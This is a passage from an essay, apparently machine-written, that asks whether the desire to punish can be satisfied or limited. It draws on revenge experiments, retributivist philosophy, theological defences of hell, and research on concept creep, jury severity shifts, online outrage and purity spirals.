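Chester and colleagues found almost the opposite with sadists, who enjoyed their aggression more than other people did only if they believed it had caused a migraine. If avengers reduce the punishment once it hurts, they seem to aim for a certain amount of pain rather than as much as possible.

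They might also have reduced it out of pity. But Mitschke, in *Facing Enemies*, reports that people reacted positively to the pain of an opponent who had provoked them, and showed distress only at the pain of one who hadn't. That looks more like satisfaction than pity. She also found that people punished much more harshly when the opponent responded with *schadenfreude*, or pleasure at another's misfortune. A guard with a personal grievance against a prisoner may therefore flog him for longer if he smirks.

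The evidence for a thermostat is still limited. The quietest blast a participant could choose was level 1, so nobody could stop. The researchers also left out people who hadn't retaliated. Some earlier experiments found that inflicting pain made people more likely to hurt the victim again, so the effect may depend on the situation.

The offender's suffering may not be enough to satisfy the punisher, either. Gollwitzer and Denzler (2009), in *What makes revenge sweet*, and Gollwitzer, Meder and Schmitt (2011) tested whether avengers only need to see the offender suffer, even from bad luck, or whether he has to understand that he is suffering because of what he did. In these studies, avengers were most satisfied when the offender said he understood. According to In-Mind, revenge without this understanding didn't make aggressive thoughts fade.

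*Get the Message* (Funk, McGeer and Gollwitzer, 2014) reports three more studies in which victims' satisfaction also depended on how the offender responded to the punishment. People could predict their satisfaction accurately when they knew in advance what the response would be. The students who mispredicted their mood in the free-rider game may therefore have imagined a chastened free rider, whereas those who actually fined her heard nothing from her.

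McCullough, in *What Does Revenge Want?*, uses these studies to challenge the common belief that revenge only disappoints. He thinks people who seek revenge want "a reformed scoundrel" and are satisfied when they get one. Fischer, Twardawski and colleagues found that victims were more satisfied by a message that the offender had changed morally than by one that restored their sense of power, though both helped.

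In these studies, the victims mostly rated their satisfaction, and the researchers didn't ask them to punish again. But if the results also apply to the demand for more punishment, a sincere apology might end a prisoner's punishment early. Solzhenitsyn asked for something similar when he wanted each surviving perpetrator to say aloud that he had been an executioner. But a prisoner who is innocent, defiant or dead can't give a sincere apology, and a guard who considers his prisoners irredeemably evil won't believe one.

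People also punish when there is no chance of an apology. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, participants paid to punish unfair players even when those players would never find out. They punished more often and spent more when the players would find out, so sending a message was one of their motives but not the only one.

Sometimes people don't need the offender to suffer much. In the experiments in *Why we don't always punish*, victims who received enough money in compensation had little desire to punish. When they could choose freely, they compensated themselves and punished the offender relatively lightly, even though they could have taken everything he had. If the second guard were like them, his lists would get shorter once the thieves had paid everybody back.

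### When someone else does the punishing

Outside the laboratory, most victims don't punish the offender themselves. In *Does perpetrator punishment satisfy victims' feelings of revenge?*, Orth (2004) asked 31 crime victims how vengeful they felt a few weeks before and a few weeks after a trial. Their feelings of revenge fell more if the sentence was severe, but those who had felt most vengeful before the trial still tended to feel most vengeful after it. In a separate group of 174 victims, the severity of the sentence made no difference to how vengeful they felt several years later.

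Orth concludes that punishment satisfies these feelings only partly and for a short time. This is probably the most realistic evidence that punishment doesn't fully satisfy people, because the crimes and sentences were real. But the two groups contained different people, so the study didn't observe relief fading in the same person. Victims whose offenders got short sentences may also have calmed down on their own in the meantime.

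People can have a lasting wish for revenge without hurting anyone. *The Psychosocial and Contextual Predictors of Revenge Desire and Attitudes* cites a study of students in which 64 per cent reported having wanted revenge, 19 per cent had acted on it, and only 1.6 per cent had used physical violence.

After bin Laden was killed, many Americans felt that justice had been done but still wanted more. *When harm done can never be balanced* (2014) summarizes two studies by Gollwitzer and colleagues, in which people who felt more strongly that justice had been achieved also had a stronger desire for further revenge on those responsible for the September 11 attacks. If satisfaction ended the desire to punish, these people should have wanted less revenge.

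That doesn't show that the killing increased their desire for revenge. People who cared most about the attacks probably felt both things more strongly. They may also have wanted no further revenge on bin Laden but still wanted to punish the other planners, because they thought each offender deserved his own punishment. Such a punisher would stop if he ran out of offenders, but he wouldn't become less eager with each one he punished.

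Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Rage and reason*, tested whether an unpunished crime makes people harsher towards somebody else. They divided 133 students into four groups, three of which watched a film clip of a man beating up a helpless teenager. Before the clip, they told one group that the man had received an appropriate punishment and another that he had escaped punishment on a technicality. They told the third group nothing about what happened to him.

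The students then took part in what they thought was an unrelated study. They read about four people whose carelessness or dishonesty had harmed someone, such as a parking attendant who left a car with a faulty brake at the top of a hill, and judged how much blame and punishment each deserved.

All three groups who watched the clip were about equally angry, but the angrier students judged the other people more harshly only in the group who thought the attacker had escaped. In that group, anger accounted for about half of the variation in harshness, compared with 3 per cent or less in the others. These students also paid less attention to whether the harm had been intentional.

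Goldberg and colleagues take this as evidence that people stop looking for someone to punish once justice has been done, even if they are still angry. If they are right, the demand for punishment can be satisfied, contrary to the argument.

The group who heard nothing about the attacker's fate is a problem for this interpretation. As far as they knew, nobody had punished him, yet their anger didn't affect their later judgements either. It seems that learning he had escaped punishment triggered the wish to punish, rather than that learning he had been punished removed it. The students also knew how the case had ended before they saw the crime, so none of them could have wanted the man punished and then had that wish fulfilled.

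If that reading is right, the second guard may care more about how many people escape punishment than about how many he has already flogged. He could be content with every flogging he has carried out and still become harsher after hearing that a prisoner had escaped.

### Revenge and duty

The guard's prisoners have done nothing to him, so he isn't avenging anything. Most of these findings are therefore hard to apply to him, including those that come closest to measuring whether people want more punishment.

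| Study | Whom the offender harmed | Who punished him | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eder and colleagues | The participant | The participant | How loud the next blast was |
| Orth | The participant | A court | How vengeful the participant still felt |
| *When harm done can never be balanced* | The participant's country, for the Americans | American forces | Desire for further revenge |
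| Goldberg and colleagues | A stranger | Somebody else, or nobody | Harshness towards other people |

No bystander in these studies personally punishes an offender and then decides whether to continue. Fincher and Tetlock's participants sentenced two rapists in a row, but they learned something new in between, so we can't tell from the second sentence whether the first satisfied them.

Bystanders probably want punishment less strongly than victims do. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, people were less likely to punish on a stranger's behalf than on their own, and spent less on punishment when they did. But a weak desire can last longer than a strong one. Bentham noted that nobody is always in a rage, but the guard can work through his list without being in one.

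A bystander may also have less reason to stop. Carlsmith and colleagues suggest that people who judge an offence from the outside, as jurors do, mainly want the offender to get what he deserves, while victims may also want to feel better. A bystander who didn't expect punishing to improve his mood won't be disappointed if it doesn't. He may also feel less ashamed, because participants in *Why we don't always punish* viewed punishment by a third party more favourably than the same punishment by the victim.

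Distance could make it harder for a punisher to tell when to stop. In experiments by Eder and colleagues, people reduced the next punishment after seeing a face in pain, but not after a verbal indication that their opponent was suffering. A minister who reads a monthly report on floggings gets only a verbal indication, so if he punishes until he sees enough suffering, he may never reach that point.

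The guard can tell more easily when he has finished. If the sentence is forty lashes, he can stop after forty, however he feels about the prisoner by then.

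## Does the idea of desert limit punishment?

A guard can stop after forty lashes only because someone decided that the prisoner deserved forty. A retributivist could object that desert limits retribution in general. If people should suffer because they deserve it, they should suffer only as much as they deserve, and a guard who goes further is no longer acting on his reason for punishing. This limit on severity is called *proportionality*.

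The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes this limit in its definition of retributive justice, so a guard who adds a forty-first lash is no longer carrying out retribution. But the definition doesn't show how people who believe in desert will behave. If most of them go past forty, prisoners suffer the extra lashes whether or not philosophers call them retribution.

### Kant's last murderer

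Kant gave the best-known defence of a strict limit in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), in a passage reprinted by Duindam in *How can punishment be justified?* Kant argues that a court must punish someone only because he has committed a crime, and that a "principle of equality" fixes the amount. He compares this principle to the needle on a pair of scales, which should lean to neither side. He says a murderer must die, but other punishments needn't copy the crime. A nobleman who insults a poorer man should apologize in public and perhaps kiss the man's hand, because a fine wouldn't bother him, while humiliation would resemble what he did to his victim.

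Kant then imagines the people of an island agreeing to dissolve their society and scatter across the world. Before they leave, he says, they must execute the last murderer in their prison, or they will share in the guilt. The execution can't protect their society, which will soon no longer exist.

Some philosophers call this kind of retributivism barbaric, and the example does show that Kant wouldn't let people off merely because punishing them had become pointless. But his islanders can stop once they have executed the last murderer, whereas a sadist would be sorry to have nobody left to punish. Kant also forbids degrading mistreatment of the condemned man and punishment out of hatred. Duindam points out that Kant even thought people had a duty to forgive one another, partly because they all have guilt of their own.

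The principle of equality forbids too little punishment as well as too much. Kant says that if doctors proposed sparing a condemned man who survived a dangerous experiment, a court should reject the proposal with contempt. So his punisher is as steady as Bentham's fanatic, but the amount of punishment he must inflict is fixed.

But even Kant's limits could be very loose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to the Notion of Retributive Proportionality*, he thought a thief should lose all rights to property. The thief would then depend on the state and could become its slave for a time, or permanently if the state wished.

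### A reason to punish or a limit on punishing

Someone who says a prisoner deserves forty lashes might mean that there is a reason to give him forty, that nobody may give him more, or both.

| What desert provides | If flogging him would do no good | If a hundred lashes would deter other criminals |
|---|---|---|
| A reason and a limit | Give him forty | Stop at forty |
| Only a limit | Give him none | Stop at forty |
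| Only a reason | Give him forty | Desert doesn't rule out a hundred |

Kant held that desert both gives a sufficient reason to punish and limits punishment. Moore also thinks desert is a sufficient reason to punish, but he accepts that other considerations can outweigh it, especially when the offence is minor. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought the general aim of punishment was to prevent crime, and that courts should pursue this aim only by punishing the guilty.

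It is hard to use desert only as a limit on punishment. If forty lashes is the most a prisoner deserves, he presumably deserves forty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that to call something deserved is to say there is a reason to give it. A reformer who appeals to desert to stop excessive floggings may therefore also be arguing for some floggings.

The argument needs a punisher who feels that a wrong is a reason to punish but feels no limit on how much. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Nozick claims that some avengers are like this but retributivists are not, because retribution has an *internal* limit, set by the seriousness of the wrong, and revenge need not have one. An internal limit follows from what the person wants. For example, someone who wants to pay back the £50 he owes doesn't need a law to stop him handing over £60.

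Rosebury (2009), in *Private Revenge and its Relation to Punishment*, accepts most of Nozick's distinctions between retribution and revenge, but points out that revenge can be strictly proportionate too. His example is a Laurel and Hardy film in which rival shopkeepers take turns damaging each other's goods. The example also shows a weakness in proportionality, because each reprisal can match the one before and both shops still end up in ruins.

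*The Enduring Pertinence of the Basic Principle of Retribution* poses a more serious challenge. It argues that proportionality is a restriction placed on retribution and doesn't reflect the desire to punish. On this view, people want moderate penalties for other reasons, such as wanting the law to symbolize opposition to cruelty. The history of "an eye for an eye" gives this some support, because the rule was originally meant to stop people from inflicting more harm than the wrongdoer had. Such a rule would have met little need if avengers had reliably stopped there on their own.

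Two guards could work at the prison for years without anyone noticing that one had an internal limit of forty lashes and the other was only obeying the rule. If the governor abolished the rule, the first guard would still stop at forty because he never wanted more, while the second might carry on.

### Lewis's definite sentence

The endless tormentors Lewis described were reformers rather than retributivists. He began his essay after reading a letter in a left-wing weekly which argued that the law should treat a certain sin as a disease. Lewis noticed that the writer objected to "not the shutting up but the letting out", because prisons released these offenders at the end of their terms to return to their old surroundings and probably relapse.

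A sentence based on desert is "definite", in Lewis's word, because it depends on what the offender has already done. A burglar can't change what he did last March, so what he deserves for it shouldn't grow while he is in prison. A sentence meant to cure him lasts until he is cured, which may never happen, and only the people treating him can say whether it has. Deterrence removes the limit that only the guilty may be punished. If the aim is only to frighten others, the authorities can use an innocent man, provided the public thinks he is guilty.

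Lewis also thought ordinary people could enforce a limit based on desert. When penalties in eighteenth-century England seemed much too harsh, juries refused to convict. A jury has no similar way to object to a treatment, because whether it works is a question for experts.

If Lewis is right, moralized punishment is most clearly open-ended when its purpose isn't retribution. But a definite sentence can still be terrible. Lewis says that deserved punishment treats a man as a person "however severely" it falls on him, and a judge can sentence someone to life in prison. Christian theologians went further and defended eternal punishment as a definite sentence.

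### An offence against an infinite being

In *Whether any sin incurs a debt of eternal punishment?*, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas states objections to eternal punishment before giving his own view. One is that a just punishment is equal to the fault, and a sin lasts only for a time. Another is that punishment is a kind of medicine, and no medicine should be infinite.

One answer is that a brief sin can be infinitely serious. In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury asked whether it would be right to glance in a direction God had forbidden if that would save the whole of creation. He concluded that it wouldn't, so even a slight sin must outweigh all of it. He was explaining why human beings couldn't make amends to God for their sins themselves.

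Aquinas based the punishment a person deserves partly on the rank of the victim. In a passage quoted by the podcast Pints With Aquinas, he says that striking someone in authority gets a greater punishment than striking anyone else. He reasoned that God's majesty is infinite, so a mortal sin against God deserves infinite punishment. Since no creature could bear infinitely intense pain, he concluded that the punishment must be infinite in duration.

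He therefore kept a limit on how bad each day in hell could be, but that doesn't limit the total. If each day there contains a fixed amount of suffering, however small, the total will exceed any finite amount after enough days.

The eighteenth-century American preacher Jonathan Edwards argued that the more someone deserves love and obedience, the greater our duty to love and obey him. God deserves infinite love, he reasoned, so disobeying him breaks an infinite obligation, and eternal punishment is exactly proportionate.

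These theologians all accepted that God could not punish people more than they deserve, but they argued that the offence was infinitely grave. This is the most troubling way for the limit to fail, because a punisher who reasons like this can inflict unlimited suffering while sincerely believing it is deserved.

The argument from rank has a gap, because even if hitting a judge is worse than hitting a gardener, it doesn't follow that hitting someone ten times as important is ten times as bad. Many people today would also say that hitting the gardener is just as bad.

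The philosopher Marilyn McCord Adams questioned whether human beings could be responsible enough to deserve hell. She imagined a parent leaving a three-year-old in a room full of explosive gas, where there is a stove with brightly coloured knobs, and telling the child not to touch them. If the child turns a knob, the child is at most slightly to blame, and the parent is much more to blame. People can't really grasp what endless suffering would be like, so Adams thought it unreasonable to hold them fully responsible for bringing it on themselves.

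In *The Injustice of Hell* (2005), Stephen Kershnar argues that nobody deserves infinite punishment because human beings don't cause infinite harm or have infinitely bad characters. A believer would be arguing in a circle by replying that someone who leads another person into hell causes infinite harm, because this reply assumes that the other person can justly be in hell.

Adams and Kershnar make the stronger case, but their replies can protect people only from punishers who accept them. The argument for unlimited punishment also doesn't depend on God. A court that considers the nation or the revolution infinitely valuable could decide that no penalty for insulting it is too severe.

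### Offences that never stop

Another defence of hell accepts that each sin is finite but holds that the damned go on hating God, and so go on deserving punishment. Aquinas argues similarly that a person who gives up eternal happiness for a passing pleasure shows that he would have enjoyed that pleasure forever if he could. God, who judges the will as well as the act, may punish him as if he had. This looks like punishing someone for things he never did. Lewis's version in *The Problem of Pain* is gentler, because he thought the damned kept the doors of hell locked from the inside.

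The same thing could happen in a prison. Suppose a man deserves a hundred days, but he keeps cursing the guards, which adds five days for every ten he serves. He serves the original hundred, then fifty more, then twenty-five, and so on, for a total of two hundred. If his sentence is *S* days and each day in prison adds *r* days, he serves *S*/(1 − *r*) days as long as *r* is less than 1. At *r* = 0.9, his hundred days become a thousand. If *r* reaches 1, he never gets out, even if each addition is proportionate to the offence that earned it.

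Even if this argument works, it doesn't show that the original offence deserved endless punishment. The man could also stop cursing. A defender of hell has to explain why none of the damned ever stop. He can't easily say they are unable to, because then it is unclear why they are to blame. Somebody who swears while he's being flogged is also less to blame than somebody who swears at a stranger, since the flogging provoked him.

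Retributivists disagree about whether repeat offenders deserve more punishment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some reject any extra punishment because it would punish the earlier crime twice. Others say that a repeat offender is also guilty of failing to organize his life to avoid reoffending. A third proposal gives first offenders a discount that shrinks with each further offence. This would cap penalties at the full amount, unlike a surcharge that grows with each offence.

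### People thought to be evil by nature

If a prisoner deserves forty lashes for a theft, his punishment is complete after the fortieth. But if the guard thinks he deserves to suffer for being evil, forty lashes don't complete it, because he will be just as evil afterward. The same applies to the survey statement about creating a hell, which referred to "evil people" and not to a particular crime.

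Most retributivists base desert on what a person has culpably done. The usual conditions for culpability also count against punishing anyone for an evil nature. To be culpable, a person must be able to understand reasons and control his actions, so a man who was born unable to do anything but evil would deserve less punishment than an ordinary criminal, or none. We might still need to lock him up to protect others, but there would be no reason to make him suffer.

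People don't seem to base punishment only on what the crime deserves. Those who see an offender as less than fully human tend to want harsher punishment, even when the crime is equally serious. Kant's theory doesn't entirely prevent this, because he wanted punishment to match the criminal's "inner wickedness". Judges can't observe inner wickedness, so a judge who already despises the prisoner can assume any amount of it and punish him accordingly.

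### No fixed scale

A guard who accepts all these limits still needs to know why the number is forty rather than twenty or eighty. Making the punishment copy the crime doesn't answer this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that taking ten dollars from someone who stole ten dollars seems too lenient, while repeatedly torturing a torturer seems far too harsh.

People agree surprisingly well about which wrongs are worse. Robinson and Kurzban (2007) found that people from a wide range of backgrounds ranked crimes consistently, even when the differences were as small as whether a thief sneaked into an open garage or broke into a locked house. But some comparisons are much harder, such as Hart's question of whether negligently causing the destruction of a city is worse than intentionally wounding one policeman.

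A ranking also doesn't determine how severe any punishment should be. Courts could rank every crime correctly and still punish them all, even murder, with fines between $1 and $100, or punish them all, even littering, with 40 to 60 years in prison. To avoid such results, philosophers suggest choosing reasonable penalties for a few crimes as anchors and fitting the rest in between. The anchors can differ between countries, so there is no single correct set.

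Anchors can also move. If the governor adds ten lashes to every sentence each year, the worst offenders will always get the most lashes, and each year's sentences will be close to the previous year's. After a decade, a man who would have received 40 lashes will receive 140.

Greg Roebuck and David Wood argue that punishers must show that a punishment isn't too severe, and that nobody can show this, so retributivists should abolish punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the milder conclusion that courts should stay at the lower end of what seems acceptable. This is sensible if punishing too much is the worse mistake. Someone who thinks punishing too little is worse could use the same uncertainty to justify the upper end. Fincher and Tetlock's covert punishers seemed more worried about letting guilty people escape.

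It is also unclear which suffering counts toward the limit. Courts usually subtract time spent in jail before the trial, so a man who waited six months serves only six months of a one-year sentence. The legal scholar Adam Kolber argues that this makes sense only if hardship counts even when nobody intended it as punishment. If the guard counts only official lashes, he can believe he has kept within the limit while ignoring the freezing cell and the prisoner's ruined health.

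### Do ordinary punishers respect proportion?

The most direct recent evidence comes from *Retributive Sentiments Track Both Deterrent and Compensatory Concerns in a Small-Scale Society* (2026), published in *Psychological Science*. It reports four experiments with 74 Mentawai people in Indonesia, who live by small-scale farming without a centralized government, and 600 people in the United States.

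The participants wanted the victim to receive the same kind of thing he had lost. They wanted harsher punishment when the victim had suffered more, even if the offender had gained no more from the offence. They also supported a penalty on top of repayment, which was higher if the offence was intentional or the offender had done it before.

So people in two very different societies adjust punishment to the harm and to how blameworthy the offender is, roughly as retributivists recommend. But someone who always wants worse offences to receive worse punishments could still want every punishment to be enormous, so adjusting punishment in this way doesn't set a maximum. The higher penalty for repeat offenders could also keep a sentence growing, as it did for the prisoner who cursed the guards, although the experiments didn't test how much people would increase it.

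*Why we don't always punish* provides better evidence of restraint, since victims punished lightly once they could compensate themselves. Participants liked compensation as much as punishment when the offence wasn't too severe, and considered it a workable response even to the worst crimes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also quotes Douglas Husak's observation that few if any retributive philosophers are enthusiastic about punishing more people. One explanation he considers is that giving people what they deserve has very little value.

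However, a sizeable minority in the six-country survey wanted endless punishment. It seems more likely that most of them weren't thinking about proportion than that they believed the worst offenders had done infinite wrong. The covert punishment in the prison experiments also suggests that some restraint depends on who might be watching.

Records of actual disputes are useful because people answering a survey don't have to live with the offender afterwards. Singh and Garfield, in *Evidence for third-party mediation but not punishment in Mentawai justice*, studied 444 offences. Most victims demanded payment, and they found no case in which an outsider directly punished the offender. Almost a fifth of the offences led to no payment, and payment was less likely between relatives.

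According to *How justice works in a small-scale society*, Mentawai people often explained unusually small or large payments by mentioning factors such as friendship or past favours, and a quarter mentioned kinship. Victims therefore seem to have based their demands on their relationship with the offender as well as on the offence. A prison guard is less likely to have such ties to his prisoners, so he would have to rely more on his idea of what they deserve.

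## Why might the number of people to be punished keep rising?

A guard who never gives anyone more than forty lashes can still spend his whole career flogging, as long as new prisoners keep arriving. But if crime falls, we might expect him to have fewer people to flog, and eventually none. The argument works only if something keeps supplying people to punish even as crime falls.

People may start treating small wrongs as crimes once serious ones become rare. Groups may become harsher as their members talk to each other, and onlookers may reward whoever condemns loudest. Failing to punish may also become an offence.

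### The society of saints

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim argued in *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895) that no society can be free of crime. He defined a crime as an act that offends very strong shared feelings. Theft would disappear only if everyone felt so strongly against it that nobody stole. But Durkheim thought that whatever strengthened those feelings would also create new crimes, because lesser wrongs that people used to tolerate would start to offend them.

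Durkheim asks us to imagine "a perfect cloister of exemplary individuals". Nobody there murders or steals, but faults that most people would consider minor cause as much scandal as ordinary offences do elsewhere. If the community has the power to punish, it will treat these faults as crimes.

Durkheim's society of saints is a thought experiment, and the scandal that a small fault causes there isn't the same as suffering. If a monk who falls asleep during prayers loses his supper at worst, the monastery contains very little suffering, even if many monks are punished. For there to be much more, the saints would have to punish small faults as severely as other people punish theft, and Durkheim gives no evidence that they would.

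### Blue dots and unethical research

Durkheim's saints have stronger feelings than other people. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) tested whether rarity alone could have a similar effect, since people tend to judge each thing against others they have recently seen.

In one experiment, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and pressed a key to say whether each was blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the others, that share started to fall after 200 dots and was only 6 per cent from the 351st dot onwards. By the end, the second group were calling some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The first group's answers hardly changed.

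The researchers then varied the experiment:

| What people judged | What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dots (39 students) | They warned students that blue dots would become rarer | The concept of blue still expanded |
| Dots (91 students) | They told some students to be consistent, and offered some of those a chance of a $10 bonus | It still expanded, though less with the bonus |
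| Dots (37 students) | They made blue dots rare suddenly for some students | It still expanded |
| Dots (22 students) | They made blue dots more common | It shrank |
| Faces (48 students) | They made threatening faces rarer | Students saw more faces as threatening |
| Research proposals | They made unethical proposals rarer | People rejected more ambiguous proposals |

The last experiment comes closest to punishment. Participants played members of an ethics committee and decided whether to allow each of 240 studies. But refusing permission for a study is very different from making the researcher suffer, and participants changed their minds mainly about borderline proposals.

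The results also don't show that the number of people punished would *rise*. Suppose the police arrest a hundred thieves a year, and theft then becomes so rare that they can find only six. If they also start arresting people who are slow to return things they have borrowed, and find twenty of those, they now arrest 26 people a year instead of a hundred. Levari and colleagues likewise claim only that an expanding concept can hide how much a problem has declined.

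The experiment in which blue dots became more common suggests that the effect can also narrow what people count as an offense. If a crime wave fills the prison with murderers, the guards may stop caring about pickpockets. An effect that adds offenders when there are few and removes them when there are many would keep supplying the guards with people to punish, but it wouldn't make the number grow forever.

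Prevalence-induced concept change may not be a general feature of human judgement, either. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, note that other researchers found it in judgements of women's body size but not men's, so stereotypes may affect whether it occurs. They also describe a later study by Levari, in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the rare category came to include more extreme examples. A few horrific murders in the news might therefore help people keep seeing petty theft as petty, but a society of saints would have no murders to compare its faults with.

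Rarity has the opposite effect in some tasks, and Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that people searching for something in an image miss it more often when it is rare. This may be because such searches have a right answer, whereas nobody can prove that a bluish-purple dot isn't blue. A small neural network that Albrecht and Spektor trained on correct answers was also biased towards the more common category. If this explanation is right, the list of offenders should grow most easily where the offence is vague, such as disloyalty, and least easily where someone can check the facts.

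The original dot experiments were small, and all the students came from one university. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page on a site where researchers propose studies to repeat, describes the effect as robust but asks for collaborators to test it again with new data.

### Juries that outbid their members

Courts and committees often decide on punishments together, so their decisions depend partly on how members influence one another. For *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) divided more than 3,000 people eligible for jury service into over 500 mock juries. The jurors considered cases in which they could order a company to pay punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company rather than compensate the victim. Each juror recorded a private judgement before the group discussed the case.

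When the juries chose a sum of money, they usually settled on more than their median member had originally wanted. In about a quarter of juries, the award was at least as high as the harshest member had originally wanted. The researchers call this a *severity shift* and think it happens because arguments for higher awards are more persuasive than arguments for lower ones. For example, a juror can easily say that a million dollars won't hurt a large company, while a juror who wants a smaller award may seem to be taking the company's side.

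Other juries rated how severe the punishment should be instead of choosing a sum of money. Discussion raised their high ratings and lowered their low ones, so when most members thought a company had done little wrong, talking about it made them more lenient. Discussion may often just push people further in the direction they already favour.

Real punishments may be more like the sums of money than the ratings, which had a maximum. Years in prison and numbers of lashes, like money, have no obvious maximum. But the juries in the study decided how much to punish one company, not how many people to punish, and nobody really had to pay. A committee might use the same kinds of argument to widen its definition of a crime, but that is a guess. The juries also met only once, so we don't know whether a committee that met every week would get harsher each time or settle down.

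Sunstein and colleagues found that discussion also made the dollar awards less predictable. This is a separate problem for someone awaiting punishment, because his sentence may depend heavily on which jury he gets.

### Likes for outrage

Someone who condemns a stranger online may get approval from thousands of people, while a juror can influence only the others in the room. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this approval leads people to express more outrage.

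The researchers collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half of the users had tweeted about the confirmation hearings of the US Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh, whom a woman had accused of sexual assault. The rest had tweeted about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane. The researchers trained a computer program on 26,000 tweets to recognize moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with a reaction such as blaming someone or wanting to punish them.

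If a user's outraged tweets got twice as many likes and shares as usual, they expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage the next day. This effect is small, and it wouldn't keep building up unless the approval kept increasing too. Users who had been tweeting for longer also responded less to recent feedback.

Users responded partly to how the feedback compared with what they were used to. They expressed more outrage after getting more approval than their average for the previous week. After getting less than that average, users in the Kavanaugh group expressed less outrage, but there was no clear effect in the United group. Approval may therefore become less rewarding as people get used to it, much as pleasure can. Someone who gets the same number of likes for every denunciation has little reason to become harsher until somebody else gets more.

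Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments, with 120 people in each, because tweets alone can't show that the likes caused the outrage. Participants scrolled through a feed, then repeatedly chose between an outraged tweet and a neutral one, trying to get as many likes as they could. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes, and participants chose them increasingly often. Participants whose feed was three-quarters outraged tweets favored outrage at the start, by odds of roughly five to one.

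These participants were following instructions to collect likes, so their choices are weak evidence of whom they wanted to punish. But the experiments show that people can quickly pick up a group's habits. On Twitter, users in more ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage, even after the researchers controlled for the users' own views, and likes affected them less. In such a network, withholding approval from the angriest people may not calm them.

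People may also copy more anger than others feel. Brady, Luo and colleagues, in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when writing their messages. Other people who read the messages thought the writers were more outraged than they had reported being. A newcomer who tries to match the group could therefore end up sounding angrier than anyone in it feels.

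Tweeting about someone is not the same as making them suffer. A tweet may get a stranger fired, or it may reach only a few people who already agreed with it. The research measured what people wrote, not what happened to the people they wrote about.

### When mercy is an offence

So far, the guard's list contains only people accused of wrongdoing. It could grow without any new wrongdoing of that kind if people who refuse to punish also count as offenders. Psychologists call punishing these people *higher-order punishment*. For example, a boss who won't discipline a dishonest employee may lose her own job.

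*When do we punish people who don't?* (Martin, Jordan and colleagues, 2019) found that, in written scenarios and economic games with real payments, people consistently punished observers who had failed to punish a wrongdoer. They were much less inclined to punish victims who had not punished the wrongdoer, and sometimes didn't punish them at all.

An important difference between revenge and moralized punishment is whether the person punishing is seen as entitled to show mercy. People may admire a man who decides not to retaliate against the neighbour who poisoned his hedge, but they may think a judge who lets the neighbour off has neglected her duty. The prison guard is in the judge's position, so his colleagues may not accept that he is entitled to show mercy.

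Kamei, Sharma and Walker found something similar in an experiment in India and the United Kingdom. Several bystanders witnessed an offence and could punish each other afterwards. In both countries, bystanders who didn't punish the offender risked punishment from the others. Bystanders in the UK punished offenders more strongly than those in India did, so this isn't found only in societies with close family ties.

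The players in these experiments lost money. They weren't flogged, and they didn't have to decide whether to report a friend. The results also don't necessarily mean more victims. If ten guards refuse to flog a thief and the governor orders all ten flogged, he has eleven people to punish instead of one. But if the threat works, all ten guards obey and only the thief suffers. Higher-order punishment adds many people to the list only when many resist. Otherwise, it mainly gives a punisher helpers, some of them reluctant.

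Some of those helpers may show enthusiasm in public. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) argue in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* that people sometimes enforce a rule they privately oppose, to show that they follow it out of conviction rather than pressure. They demonstrated this in laboratory experiments involving a wine tasting and an academic text. A guard who secretly pities the prisoners might therefore be quick to report a colleague for flogging them too gently.

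In *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan examine this theory and point out that it implies a group will keep enforcing a rule as long as it has insecure members who want to look sincere. This works only if other people believe them. Once everybody suspects that frightened guards make the most reports, a report is no longer good evidence of sincerity. A frightened guard can then give up on looking sincere or make a greater sacrifice, such as reporting his brother.

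### Purity spirals

Members of a group may compete to show their loyalty through increasingly extreme measures, including crueller punishments for opponents. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* calls this a *purity spiral*. In the most extreme version that Althaus and colleagues imagine, anyone who proposes "mere execution" instead of eternal torture risks being called weak or a traitor.

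They also suggest that fanatics could keep widening the definition of an enemy, so that there would always be somebody left to punish. In the scenario they imagine, fanatics have already won and killed everyone they originally hated, so the next victims would have to come from their own side. Fanatics have often turned on people who shared most of their beliefs, as when Stalin had Trotskyists executed and ISIS murdered other Muslims for not being pious enough.

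If purity spirals happen, the argument can do without an assumption it seems to need, that someone in the group wants unlimited punishment. Each member might be content with forty lashes, as long as nobody else proposes fifty. But if each member aims to be a little harsher than the others, no fixed amount can satisfy everyone.

Nobody has measured this in an experiment, and Althaus and colleagues call these ideas speculative and "admittedly far-fetched". They cite the Terror in the French Revolution and Mao's Cultural Revolution, but people in both also had ordinary reasons to denounce others, such as wanting to get rid of a rival. To test the explanation, we would need to know whether members who proposed harsher punishments gained status, and whether others then went further.

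### Fatigue, forgiveness and fear

Fatigue is one of several things that could stop the list from growing. Brady and colleagues discuss "outrage fatigue", the idea that feeling outraged is exhausting and so fades over time. They didn't test it, but they suggest that people on social media might keep expressing outrage after they stop feeling it. Similarly, a prison guard could sign an order for a flogging when he is too tired to be angry.

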